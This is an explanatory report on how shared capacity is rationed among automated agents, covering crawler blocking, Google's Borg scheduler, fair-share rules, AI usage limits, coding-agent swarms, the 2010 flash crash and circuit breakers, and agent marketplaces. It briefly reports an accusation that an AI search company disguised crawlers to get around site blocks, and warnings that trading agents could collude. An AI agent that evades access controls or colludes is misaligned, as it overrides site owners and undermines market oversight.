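Websites are refusing crawlers more often. TechnologyChecker analysed Cloudflare data and found that the share of crawler requests ending in a 4xx error rose from 14% to 37% in a year. These errors include 429 rate-limit refusals and outright blocks, but also missing pages, so the share of requests refused is lower.

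A few companies hold much of the power to refuse bots access to websites. Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers by default on sites new to its network. It also sells the tools that identify bots and runs a market in which AI companies can pay for access, so it gains when sites shut crawlers out. A large AI company can negotiate with Cloudflare and major publishers, but the developer of a new agent may find much of the web closed to it until a few gatekeepers recognise it.

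Google is a partial exception, because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. Weiss and colleagues estimate that about 88% of sites' referral visits come from Google, so few sites can block it without losing many visitors. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in complaining about this, but the problem is real. Access rules restrict a newcomer more than a company that sites depend on, even if the newcomer causes far less load.

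People also disagree about whether a user's agent counts as a bot. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that the traffic came from an assistant fetching pages for users, which Cloudflare had mistaken for a crawler collecting pages in bulk. Disguising an agent makes every site's rules harder to enforce, whatever the motive. But an agent that opens ten pages for someone planning a trip puts about as much load on a server as that person would. The risk of overload is a good reason to limit how fast such an agent works, but a weak reason to ban it. A shop that bans it is more likely to be protecting its advertising or its direct contact with customers than its servers.

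Even a non-profit's rate limits can shut out the people it relies on. When Wikimedia announced its limits, a volunteer on its developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026), objected that contributors might not bother with a small analysis if getting approval took a month of discussion. Wikimedia staff replied that the allowance for logged-in users should be enough for most bots, and that tools running on Wikimedia's own servers were exempt. Another volunteer on the list wrote that every tool they had recommended in a 2024 talk was now heavily rate-limited.

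Anonymous tokens could make some of these checks less intrusive. Under Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, an issuer checks a user once and hands out a batch of tokens, perhaps 100 a day. The user's agent sends one with each request. The site can tell that a token is genuine and unused but not whose it is, so it can limit traffic without tracking anyone. However, an issuer that most sites trust would be a gatekeeper too.

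## Shared computing: quotas, fair shares and locks

A company that owns a cluster of computers knows which account submitted each job, whereas a public website often cannot tell who is behind a request. The company can also refuse a job before it starts or stop one that is already running. Shared computing therefore shows what allocation rules can achieve when users cannot ignore them.

### How Google's Borg allocates machines

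*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that assigns Google's internal jobs to its machines. The machines were divided into groups, typically of about 10,000, and thousands of users shared most groups. Some jobs were services such as Gmail and web search, which have to respond in a fraction of a second and should never stop. Others were batch jobs, which ran for a few seconds to a few days and could usually wait.

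To run jobs on Borg, a team first buys a quota, the right to request up to a certain amount of processing, memory and disk space at a given priority, usually for some months. Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds its owner's quota.

Borg then considers the accepted jobs in order of priority, rotating among users whose jobs have the same priority. The priority bands, from highest to lowest, are monitoring, production, batch and best effort. If the machine it chooses for a task has too little room, Borg preempts (kills) lower-priority tasks there, starting with the lowest, until the new one fits. The killed tasks go back into the queue. A task can request a warning so that it has time to save its work, but the warning arrives only about 80% of the time.

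Preemption can set off a cascade, as urgent flights did in CNA's drone simulations. Google prevents most such cascades by not letting production tasks preempt one another.

Borg quota costs more at higher priorities, which discourages users from calling every job urgent. Everyone has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but a job there may wait a long time. In the Alaskan drone trial, someone relabelled a flight as urgent. A Borg user who did the same with a job would need production quota, and Google sells no more of that than the machines can supply.

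### Lending out unused reservations

Charging teams for quota doesn't stop them from hoarding it. Verma and colleagues found that many teams bought more than they needed, as insurance against future shortages. Teams also requested more for each task than it would use, because Borg normally kills a task that exceeds its memory request.

Borg lends the unused part of a task's request to jobs that it can interrupt. It first sets aside everything the task requested. After five minutes, it slowly reduces this amount towards what the task is using plus a safety margin, and it raises the amount again quickly if use goes up. Batch jobs can run in the space this frees, but production jobs never depend on it.

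Suppose a service requests 24 of a machine's 32 processors but normally uses eight. Borg adds a margin of four and sets aside 12, which leaves 20 for batch work. Setting aside all 24 would leave only eight. If the service suddenly needs all 24, Borg slows or kills some of the batch work.

In simulations based on real workloads, running production and other jobs on separate machines would have required 20–30% more machines in the median case than running them together. But processors performed about 3% worse in shared groups than in dedicated ones.

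Many AI agents could use interruptible capacity. An agent that summarises documents overnight loses little from an interruption if it saves its progress and resumes an hour later, whereas one talking to a customer needs reserved capacity. Interruptible access suits drones less well, because a drone can't pause a delivery halfway through a block of borrowed airspace.

Borg also reduces the risk of relying on a central controller by running five copies of it at once. If the copy in charge fails, another usually takes over in about ten seconds. Tasks that are already running continue in the meantime.

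### Fair shares of several resources

Quotas require someone to set prices and plan capacity months ahead. Giving everyone an equal share is simpler, but it isn't obvious what "equal" means when one user mostly needs processors and another mostly needs memory. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed giving each user the same share of its dominant resource, which is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply.

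In the standard example, a system has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. B goes first because its tasks are larger by this measure.

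| Next task | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3/9 | 3 | 1 GB |
| A | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 GB |

The processors are now all in use, with A running three tasks and B running two. Algebra gives the same answer. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares mean 2x/9 = y/3, so x = 1.5y. The processor limit is x + 3y = 9, which gives y = 2 and x = 3.

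Both users do better than if they had split the system in half. With 4.5 processors and 9 GB each, A could run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5, assuming they can run part of a task.

### Which lies pay

A user cannot gain by misstating the proportions in which it needs resources. If A claims that each task takes two processors instead of one, the processors run out sooner and A ends up with 9 GB, enough for 2.25 real tasks instead of three. If it claims 6 GB per task instead of four, it receives more memory but only 2.25 processors, so it can again run only 2.25 tasks. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah proved in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (2015) that even users who coordinate their lies cannot all gain.

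But the proof assumes that tasks can be split, and most real tasks can't. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, points out that users can then gain by overstating the size of their tasks. Suppose two users share ten processors and each of their tasks needs one. If both are honest, they get five processors each. If one claims its tasks need nine each, the scheduler gives it nine as soon as its turn comes, and the other user gets one.

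Metin's alternative first calculates each user's share and then rounds it down to a whole number of tasks. The liar's share is five processors, too few for a nine-processor task, so it gets nothing at this stage. But a user whose tasks really need nine processors would also get nothing. Parkes and colleagues show that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can make honesty every user's best strategy, waste nothing and guarantee everyone at least what an equal split would give.

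False identities are a bigger problem among rival users. If A registers as two users in the standard example, A's total rises from 3 tasks to about 4.15, and B's falls from 2 to 1.38. A company can easily prevent this among its own staff, but a service open to the public faces the same difficulty as websites that limit requests by address.

The rule can also produce a division that the hardware can't deliver. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) splits the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two machines, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. A can now run only one task on each machine, so it can't run its third task.

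Even where the rule works, it ignores urgency. A user with a trivial job has the same claim as one whose customers are waiting, so an owner who wants urgent jobs to run first still needs priorities. Verma and colleagues write that Borg's quotas reduced the need for rules like this one.

### Rationing access to AI models in 2026

AI companies control access to their models in much the same way, and in 2026 several had to ration it. In April, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant (Willison, *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, 2026). In its notice, GitHub attributed this to long agent sessions running in parallel and said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the plan's price. It also tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the cheaper Pro plan.

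GitHub set two limits on the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model processes, with expensive models counting for more. A session limit protects the service at busy times, and a weekly limit controls the total cost of long-running jobs. GitHub also advised subscribers close to their limits to run fewer agents in parallel. It began gradually reopening sign-ups in June, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

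Anthropic rationed usage by time of day. In March, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to an employee, users of the free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowances faster between 5 and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. Weekly limits did not change. About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have reached before.

Anthropic later removed the peak-hours reduction for its coding agent, Claude Code, on Pro and Max accounts and doubled its five-hour limits on paid plans. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increases to new computing capacity, including more than 220,000 processors at one SpaceX data centre.

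Unlike a flat weekly limit, the peak-hours rule gave users a reason to delay work that could wait. If an agent has a report to finish by tomorrow, it can start after 11 am and do more with the same allowance. This kind of rule suits agents better than people, since agents can work at night as easily as during the day.

OpenAI changed its limits too. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints, reports that in late August the company restored a five-hour cap it had dropped earlier in the summer. Barlow's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it had metered GPT-6.2, after which paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. An allowance that had covered ten tasks might now cover only seven.

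Such changes make it hard to plan a long job. One user in the collection had saved most of a weekly allowance when an unexpected reset made the saving pointless. People who expect this will use their allowance early, which adds to the load the limits are meant to spread out. Google's teams, by contrast, buy a stated amount of production capacity for months at a time. Providers of AI subscriptions probably sell more than they could deliver if everyone used the full allowance at once, so they have to adjust the limits when usage habits change.

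### Agents that change the same files

Adding computing capacity does not prevent every conflict. Suppose two agents sell tickets from one database. Both read that ten are left before either updates the count, so each sells one and writes nine. They have sold two tickets, but the database shows nine left instead of eight.

A lock prevents this. The first agent locks the record, and the second must wait until the first has finished. But if one agent has locked file X and needs file Y while another has locked Y and needs X, both wait forever. Programmers usually avoid this by making every program take its locks in the same order.

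The alternative, optimistic concurrency control, lets everyone read and work freely but checks for changes at the end. Each record has a version number. The second ticket agent tries to write nine, but the database rejects the write because the version has changed since the agent read it. The agent reads the record again and writes eight. Providers of drone traffic services use version numbers for the same purpose, and Borg's scheduler similarly works from a copy of the system's state.

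Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried both methods with large groups of coding agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first attempt, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

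For example, if each agent needs a shared lock for 40% of the time its task takes, the lock can support at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 agents working at full speed, and the rest must wait. Twenty agents could all work at full speed only if each held the lock for no more than 5% of its time.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic checks, which were simpler and less fragile. With this method, agents sometimes have to repeat work, and how much they repeat depends on how often they touch the same thing. Suppose each agent changes one file, chosen at random from 1,000, and every other agent completes one change in the meantime. With 20 agents, the chance that someone else has changed the same file is 1 − 0.999¹⁹, or about 2%. With 300 agents, it is 26%. If the 20 agents all work on the same 20 files, it is 62%.

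The agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which Lin attributes to the lack of hierarchy. The optimistic checks may have added to the problem, because the longer a change takes, the more chances other agents have to make it out of date.

### Splitting the work among hundreds of agents

Dividing the work in advance worked better. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents each completed one task without coordinating with the others. Another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and merged all changes, but removed this role because it became a bottleneck. The workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

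With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a new web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. They all sent their changes to the same branch, but Lin reports few conflicts. The random-choice calculation predicts many more, so the planners probably kept most workers in different parts of the code.

A million lines in a week is about 6,000 an hour, or only 20 per agent if 300 were running. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens across its experiments. If the browser accounted for even one trillion, each line took about a million tokens, presumably spent mostly on reading code and on work that later changed. Fortune (2026) described the results as buggy and incomplete, and warned that running swarms of agents for days or weeks is expensive. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and Cursor did not publish a comparison with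 the same project done by fewer agents.

Carlini's experiment with 16 agents also went well once each agent had different bugs to fix. Both cases suggest that the number of agents a project can use depends on how many separate tasks someone can find in it.

### When extra agents stop helping

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of this limit, as part of a study of how populations of misaligned agents might grow. They note that in one experiment on reproducing software, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Going from 512 agents to 1,024 would then help only as much as going from one to two. Their model also allows for congestion, which can make the total fall. The useful work of N agents is

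C(N) = a × N × e^(−N/N₀)

where a is the work that one agent does without interference, and N₀ sets how quickly they get in one another's way. The total is highest when N = N₀. Crawley and Tanaka use N₀ = 1,500 purely as an illustration, which gives these results:

| Agents | Work per agent, compared with no interference | Total work (in undisturbed agents) | Gain from one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|
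| 300 | 82% | 246 | 0.65 |
| 750 | 61% | 455 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 37% | 552 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 14% | 406 | −0.14 |

An owner who pays for the agents should stop adding them well before the peak. If running an agent costs half the value of an undisturbed agent's work, the best number is about 470, the point at which one more agent adds as much value as it costs.

N₀ depends on how the agents coordinate as well as on the agents themselves. Cursor's 20 agents had the throughput of two or three, so N₀ would have been only about ten if they followed this curve. With planners and workers, it must have been far higher. That is a rough guess from a single observation, and nobody has measured the full curve for coding agents.

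Crawley and Tanaka point out that the total levels off instead of falling if surplus agents can sit idle or split into independent groups. A single owner can arrange this by pausing the agents it doesn't need. Rival owners can't pause one another's agents, and an owner that pauses its own agent loses that agent's output.

Suppose instead that many rivals each run one agent at the same cost as before, half the value of an undisturbed agent's work. A newcomer compares that cost with what its own agent will produce and ignores the slowdown it causes for everyone else. Under the same formula, rivals therefore keep joining until each agent produces only half of what it could alone, which happens at about 1,040 agents. Together these agents do more work than the single owner's 470, but running them costs as much as their work is worth. If an agent costs only a fifth of the value of an undisturbed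 agent's work, rivals keep joining until there are about 2,400, well past the peak.

Agents with the same owner can still come into conflict, as Anthropic found when it gave three of them incompatible instructions for one program. But Anthropic could have ended that conflict by changing the instructions. When the owners are rivals, an entry fee could partly substitute for a single owner's control. In the example with 470 agents, a fee equal to 23% of an undisturbed agent's output would make the rivals stop adding agents at the number a single owner would choose. Someone would have to know the right fee, though, and be able to keep out any agent whose owner didn't pay it.

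## Stock exchanges and agent marketplaces: when the fastest request wins

For decades, stock exchanges have dealt with automated traders working for rival owners. An exchange decides whose order comes first and can stop all trading on its systems, whereas no one can stop all the agents visiting websites.

### Price first, then time

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Many exchanges rank these offers by price-time priority, which puts the best price first and ranks offers at the same price by arrival time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange applies this rule to the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

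Suppose A offers 100 shares at $10.00, B offers 100 at the same price a millisecond later, and C offers 100 at $10.01. A buyer who wants 150 shares gets 100 from A and 50 from B. To get ahead of A, B would have had to arrive sooner or cut its price by at least one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows. Cutting the price by one tick on the E-mini costs the seller $12.50 per contract, so a trader with many contracts to sell may prefer to spend the money on a faster connection.

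Speed matters even more when prices move. If news suddenly makes the share worth $10.05, A has to cancel its $10.00 offer before a buyer's order arrives, or the buyer gets the extra five cents a share. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of such races in the E-mini. When high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very often, were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds.

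A trader can gain from being a few microseconds faster, just as a drone operator could gain from filing half an hour early. On some blockchains, traders can instead buy priority with fees. An order on an exchange is a firmer commitment than an airspace reservation, because anyone can accept it while it stands. But traders can usually cancel an order for free, which weakens the commitment.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

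On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In a joint report, the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fall largely to one sale (*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010).

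At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and others bought at first but soon began selling too. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders were by then passing the same contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they accounted for over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the volume, but increased their own holdings by only about 200, according to the report's figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, the buy orders left in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

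A program that sells in proportion to volume will sell faster in these conditions. Total volume in those 14 seconds was about 55,000 contracts, and 9% of that is nearly 5,000, about 25 times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed. The program's own sales could also have sped it up. If each contract it sold changed hands m times before reaching a buyer who kept it, then for every 100 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 9 in the next, and those would generate 9 × m trades. If m exceeded about 11, the program would sell faster every minute because of its own sales alone. Resales inflated the volume the program relied on, much as retries inflate the apparent demand on an overloaded server.

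The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it does when a cascade of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The price stabilised and soon began to recover.

Trading in individual shares and funds continued to deteriorate. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

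### What caused it

The sale happened, but its importance is disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had only placed offers and waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Menkveld and Yueshen that about half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. They tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund group was trying to sell 75,000. On this evidence, the traders who normally buy from sellers and hold the contracts until other buyers arrive had too little capacity for an order of that size, and the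 crash did not require any program to malfunction.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash Sarao had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to two of the counts the following year. Spoofing could have made selling pressure look heavier than it was and discouraged buyers, so his case is compatible with the regulators' account. It remains unclear how much the spoofing and the causes the regulators identified each contributed to the crash.

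### Halts, bands and limits

In 2010, market-wide halts required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the crash stopped just short of that. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, trading pauses for individual shares began as a pilot in June 2010, and in May 2012 the SEC approved both price bands to replace those pauses and more sensitive market-wide halts.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
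| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band | A trade would be more than 5% from the share's recent average price for most large companies, or 10% for most others | The trade cannot happen, and a five-minute pause follows if trading does not return to the band within 15 seconds |
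| Pre-trade limit | An order exceeds a credit limit or looks like a mistake | The broker's system rejects it |
| Kill switch | Losses or exposure pass a set level, or someone presses the button | The system cancels the trader's open orders and blocks new ones |

The bands are based on the average price over the preceding five minutes, and they are wider for low-priced shares and at certain times of day. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the SEC's Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, among the main safeguards of this period.

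On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Market Access Rule, which requires pre-trade limits, was already in force, but Knight's checks did not stop the orders. A kill switch triggered after five minutes could have prevented most of the loss. Exchanges have since offered such switches more widely, but someone still has to choose a threshold that catches faults without cutting off legitimate traders on busy days.

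### Do halts calm a market or drain it?

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do this, the price reaches the threshold that triggers the halt sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were close together, anyone who could not sell soon after the first halt risked having to wait until the next day. The rule ended trading early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended it after four days.

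US thresholds are further apart. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. Four days cannot rule out a magnet effect before the first threshold, but they suggest that a halt does not always start a rush towards the next one. No one has tested whether AI agents would be more prone to such a rush. They could all know the threshold and calculate the distance to it, and the road experiment showed that a population can behave very badly when every agent tries to anticipate the others.

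The price bands had a harder test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off a global sell-off. E-mini trading was paused from 9:25 until 9:30, just before the share market opened, and the largest S&P 500 fund opened 5.2% down, according to the SEC's research note, excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time at the New York Stock Exchange, so traders had to price many funds without knowing what their holdings were worth.

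The bands triggered 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80% of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses in funds resulted from a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of traders willing to take the other side. Both had also occurred in 2010.

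The bands also obstructed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $95 has traded at around $70 for five minutes in a panic. With a 10% band, nobody can pay more than $77, even if buyers would pay $90. The band blocks this return to a sensible price just as it would block a disturbance. A similar problem arose when a share had no opening trade, because the system set its first band around the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell, which was often far from a realistic price. The exchanges changed this in July 2016.

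Exchanges had also responded to the volatility at different times and in different ways, which made matters worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They later agreed on common procedures. When trading halts in a fund but continues elsewhere in its holdings, or the reverse, traders lose the information they need to keep the two prices in line.

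### Treating a millisecond as a tie

Halts deal with the consequences of very fast trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes removing much of the reward for speed through frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price instead of one at a time.

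Suppose one share is on sale at $10.00. Buyer A would pay up to $10.02, and A's order arrives 40 milliseconds into the interval. Buyer B would pay up to $10.04, but B's order arrives a millisecond later. In continuous trading, A gets the share for $10.00 because A's order came first. In a batch auction, the two orders count as simultaneous, so B's higher bid wins. Only B is willing to buy at a price between $10.02 and $10.04, so the exchange might set $10.03. The seller then receives three cents more than in continuous trading, and A could have won only by bidding more.

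Batches also protect traders whose prices have gone out of date. Suppose a market maker and nine rivals are equally fast and see the same news at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its old offer while the rivals try to accept it. When an exchange handles messages one by one, the cancellation comes first only one time in ten. To cover its losses the rest of the time, the market maker has to charge everyone more. In a batch auction, the cancellation takes effect before any trade if it arrives in the same interval as the rivals' orders.

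Faster equipment does not solve this problem. Budish and colleagues studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders spent heavily on speed, and the main result was that faster traders took the profit.

A small speed advantage still helps in a batch auction if news breaks just before an interval ends. With a one-millisecond advantage, that happens 1% of the time if intervals last 100 milliseconds and 10% of the time if they last 10 milliseconds. In 2013, Budish and colleagues suggested one-second intervals. Longer intervals protect slower traders better, but everyone waits longer to learn whether they have traded.

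In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also predicted that batching would attract more standing orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. Batching every tenth of a second would not by itself have brought in buyers for 75,000 contracts. However, the five-second pause in 2010 offers some support for the prediction, since it worked like a single long batch in which orders built up before an auction. The main US share exchanges still trade continuously, and Taiwan's exchange, which used to match orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

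### Agents that take the first offer

A tenth of a second is too short to put AI agents on equal terms, because language models may take from a second to several minutes to reply. The same race can still develop among agents, but on a slower timescale.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study buying and selling agents. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives offers and pays for one. Each business's agent answers questions and makes offers. All messages pass through a central server. The researchers invented customers for Mexican restaurants and home contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times.

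A customer's gain is the value of having the whole request met, minus the price paid. This value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, the value is $40, so a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the parking they asked for loses the full $15, because a partial match has no value.

When given only the three best-matching businesses, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities such as parking.

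However, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although in the mildest case they report, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so the bias was specific to the order of replies.

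The researchers used three identical businesses to test the effect of search position. If they also used identical businesses to test the order of offers, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one, and the agents were breaking a tie by arrival time, as an exchange does. But an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't know whether there is a tie. Suppose prices for the same meal are spread evenly between $16 and $24. On average, the first offer costs $20 and the cheapest of three costs $18. An exchange would always compare prices before arrival times. If its customers were agents like these, a restaurant could win more orders by buying a faster computer than by cutting its prices.

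In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and some chose badly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses also makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

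Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found but got no better results. On a real platform, this habit would create extra work for businesses. If 100 customers' agents each contact three of 300 businesses, the average business answers one enquiry. If each agent contacts 100 businesses, the average business answers about 33 enquiries, but there are still only 100 orders in total. The businesses in the experiment had menus and prices but no limit on stock or seats, so the experiment did not test what happens when many agents want the last table.

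All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing. Whether or not they do, a marketplace could hold all offers for 30 seconds, then show them to the customer's agent together in random order. This would effectively be a batch auction, and the delay would matter very little to a customer ordering dinner. Bansal and colleagues did not test this design.

### When agents trade alike

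Similar agents may also want to sell at the same time, though the experimental evidence is more reassuring than one might expect. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language-model traders priced assets closer to their underlying value than people do and produced no large bubbles. Other experiments found that models relied mainly on their private information rather than following the crowd, although telling them to maximise profit could make them herd.

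But the traders in the 2025 study also varied less in their strategies than people do. A market needs some disagreement, because every seller needs a buyer. If most traders decide to sell a share at the same moment, its price may have to fall a long way before anyone buys it, even if each of them reasoned sensibly.

Financial authorities have become more concerned about this. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, but named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The same month, Michael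 Barr of the US Federal Reserve pointed to traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and warned that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

These warnings are about the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents still have a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on. The Bank and the UK's financial conduct regulator published a survey in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, about 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

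The Bank is also running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements in which language-model agents manage investments (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The aim is to find out what makes agents act alike and whether anything can be done about it. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

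### Which rules need a single venue

Price-time priority requires one order book and one clock, since it is hard to determine which of two messages came first when they reach servers in different cities. The five-second pause in 2010 worked partly because the E-mini traded on only one exchange. If it had also traded on a second, sellers could have continued there. Batch auctions have the same weakness, because traders would still race to any exchange that kept continuous trading.

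US shares trade on many exchanges, so the price bands and market-wide halts rely on a common plan that the regulator can enforce. This is a federated system, like the one for drones over Dallas, except that no US exchange can opt out. Even compulsory rules can fail when participants apply them differently, as happened in August 2015.

Pre-trade limits and kill switches are easier to copy because they work at the point where one user's orders enter the system. A company that runs AI agents could cap how much each may spend in an hour and cut off any that behaves strangely, without asking anyone else. These controls limit the damage from a fault like Knight's, but they do not help when thousands of agents stay within their limits and all sell at the same time, just as a rate limit for each visitor does not cap a website's total traffic.

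A shopping platform with a central server, like Microsoft's simulated one, could adopt any of these rules. Agents that deal directly with thousands of separate websites have no common exchange that could pause them. The companies that supply their models may be the nearest substitute. Most agent products rely on three model families, so a provider could stop a large share of all agents at once, but this would include agents doing unrelated and perhaps urgent work. A provider would also see only its own customers' activity, whereas an exchange sees every order in its market.

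## Trading bots on blockchains: paying for priority

A blockchain is a shared record of payments and programs that many computers keep in sync. A public blockchain, like a website, takes requests from anyone. Limits on each account would be as easy to evade as they are on websites, so the networks ration their capacity by price instead. Trading bots with rival owners compete hardest for that capacity. These bots are simpler than AI agents, but their contests are unusually easy to study because the networks publish their fee rules and the chain records many failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

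### Why a place in the order is worth money

A blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, which can run programs as well as record payments, every transaction uses gas, a measure of the computing steps it needs, and every block has a gas limit. The sender offers a price per unit of gas, and the fee is that price multiplied by the gas used.

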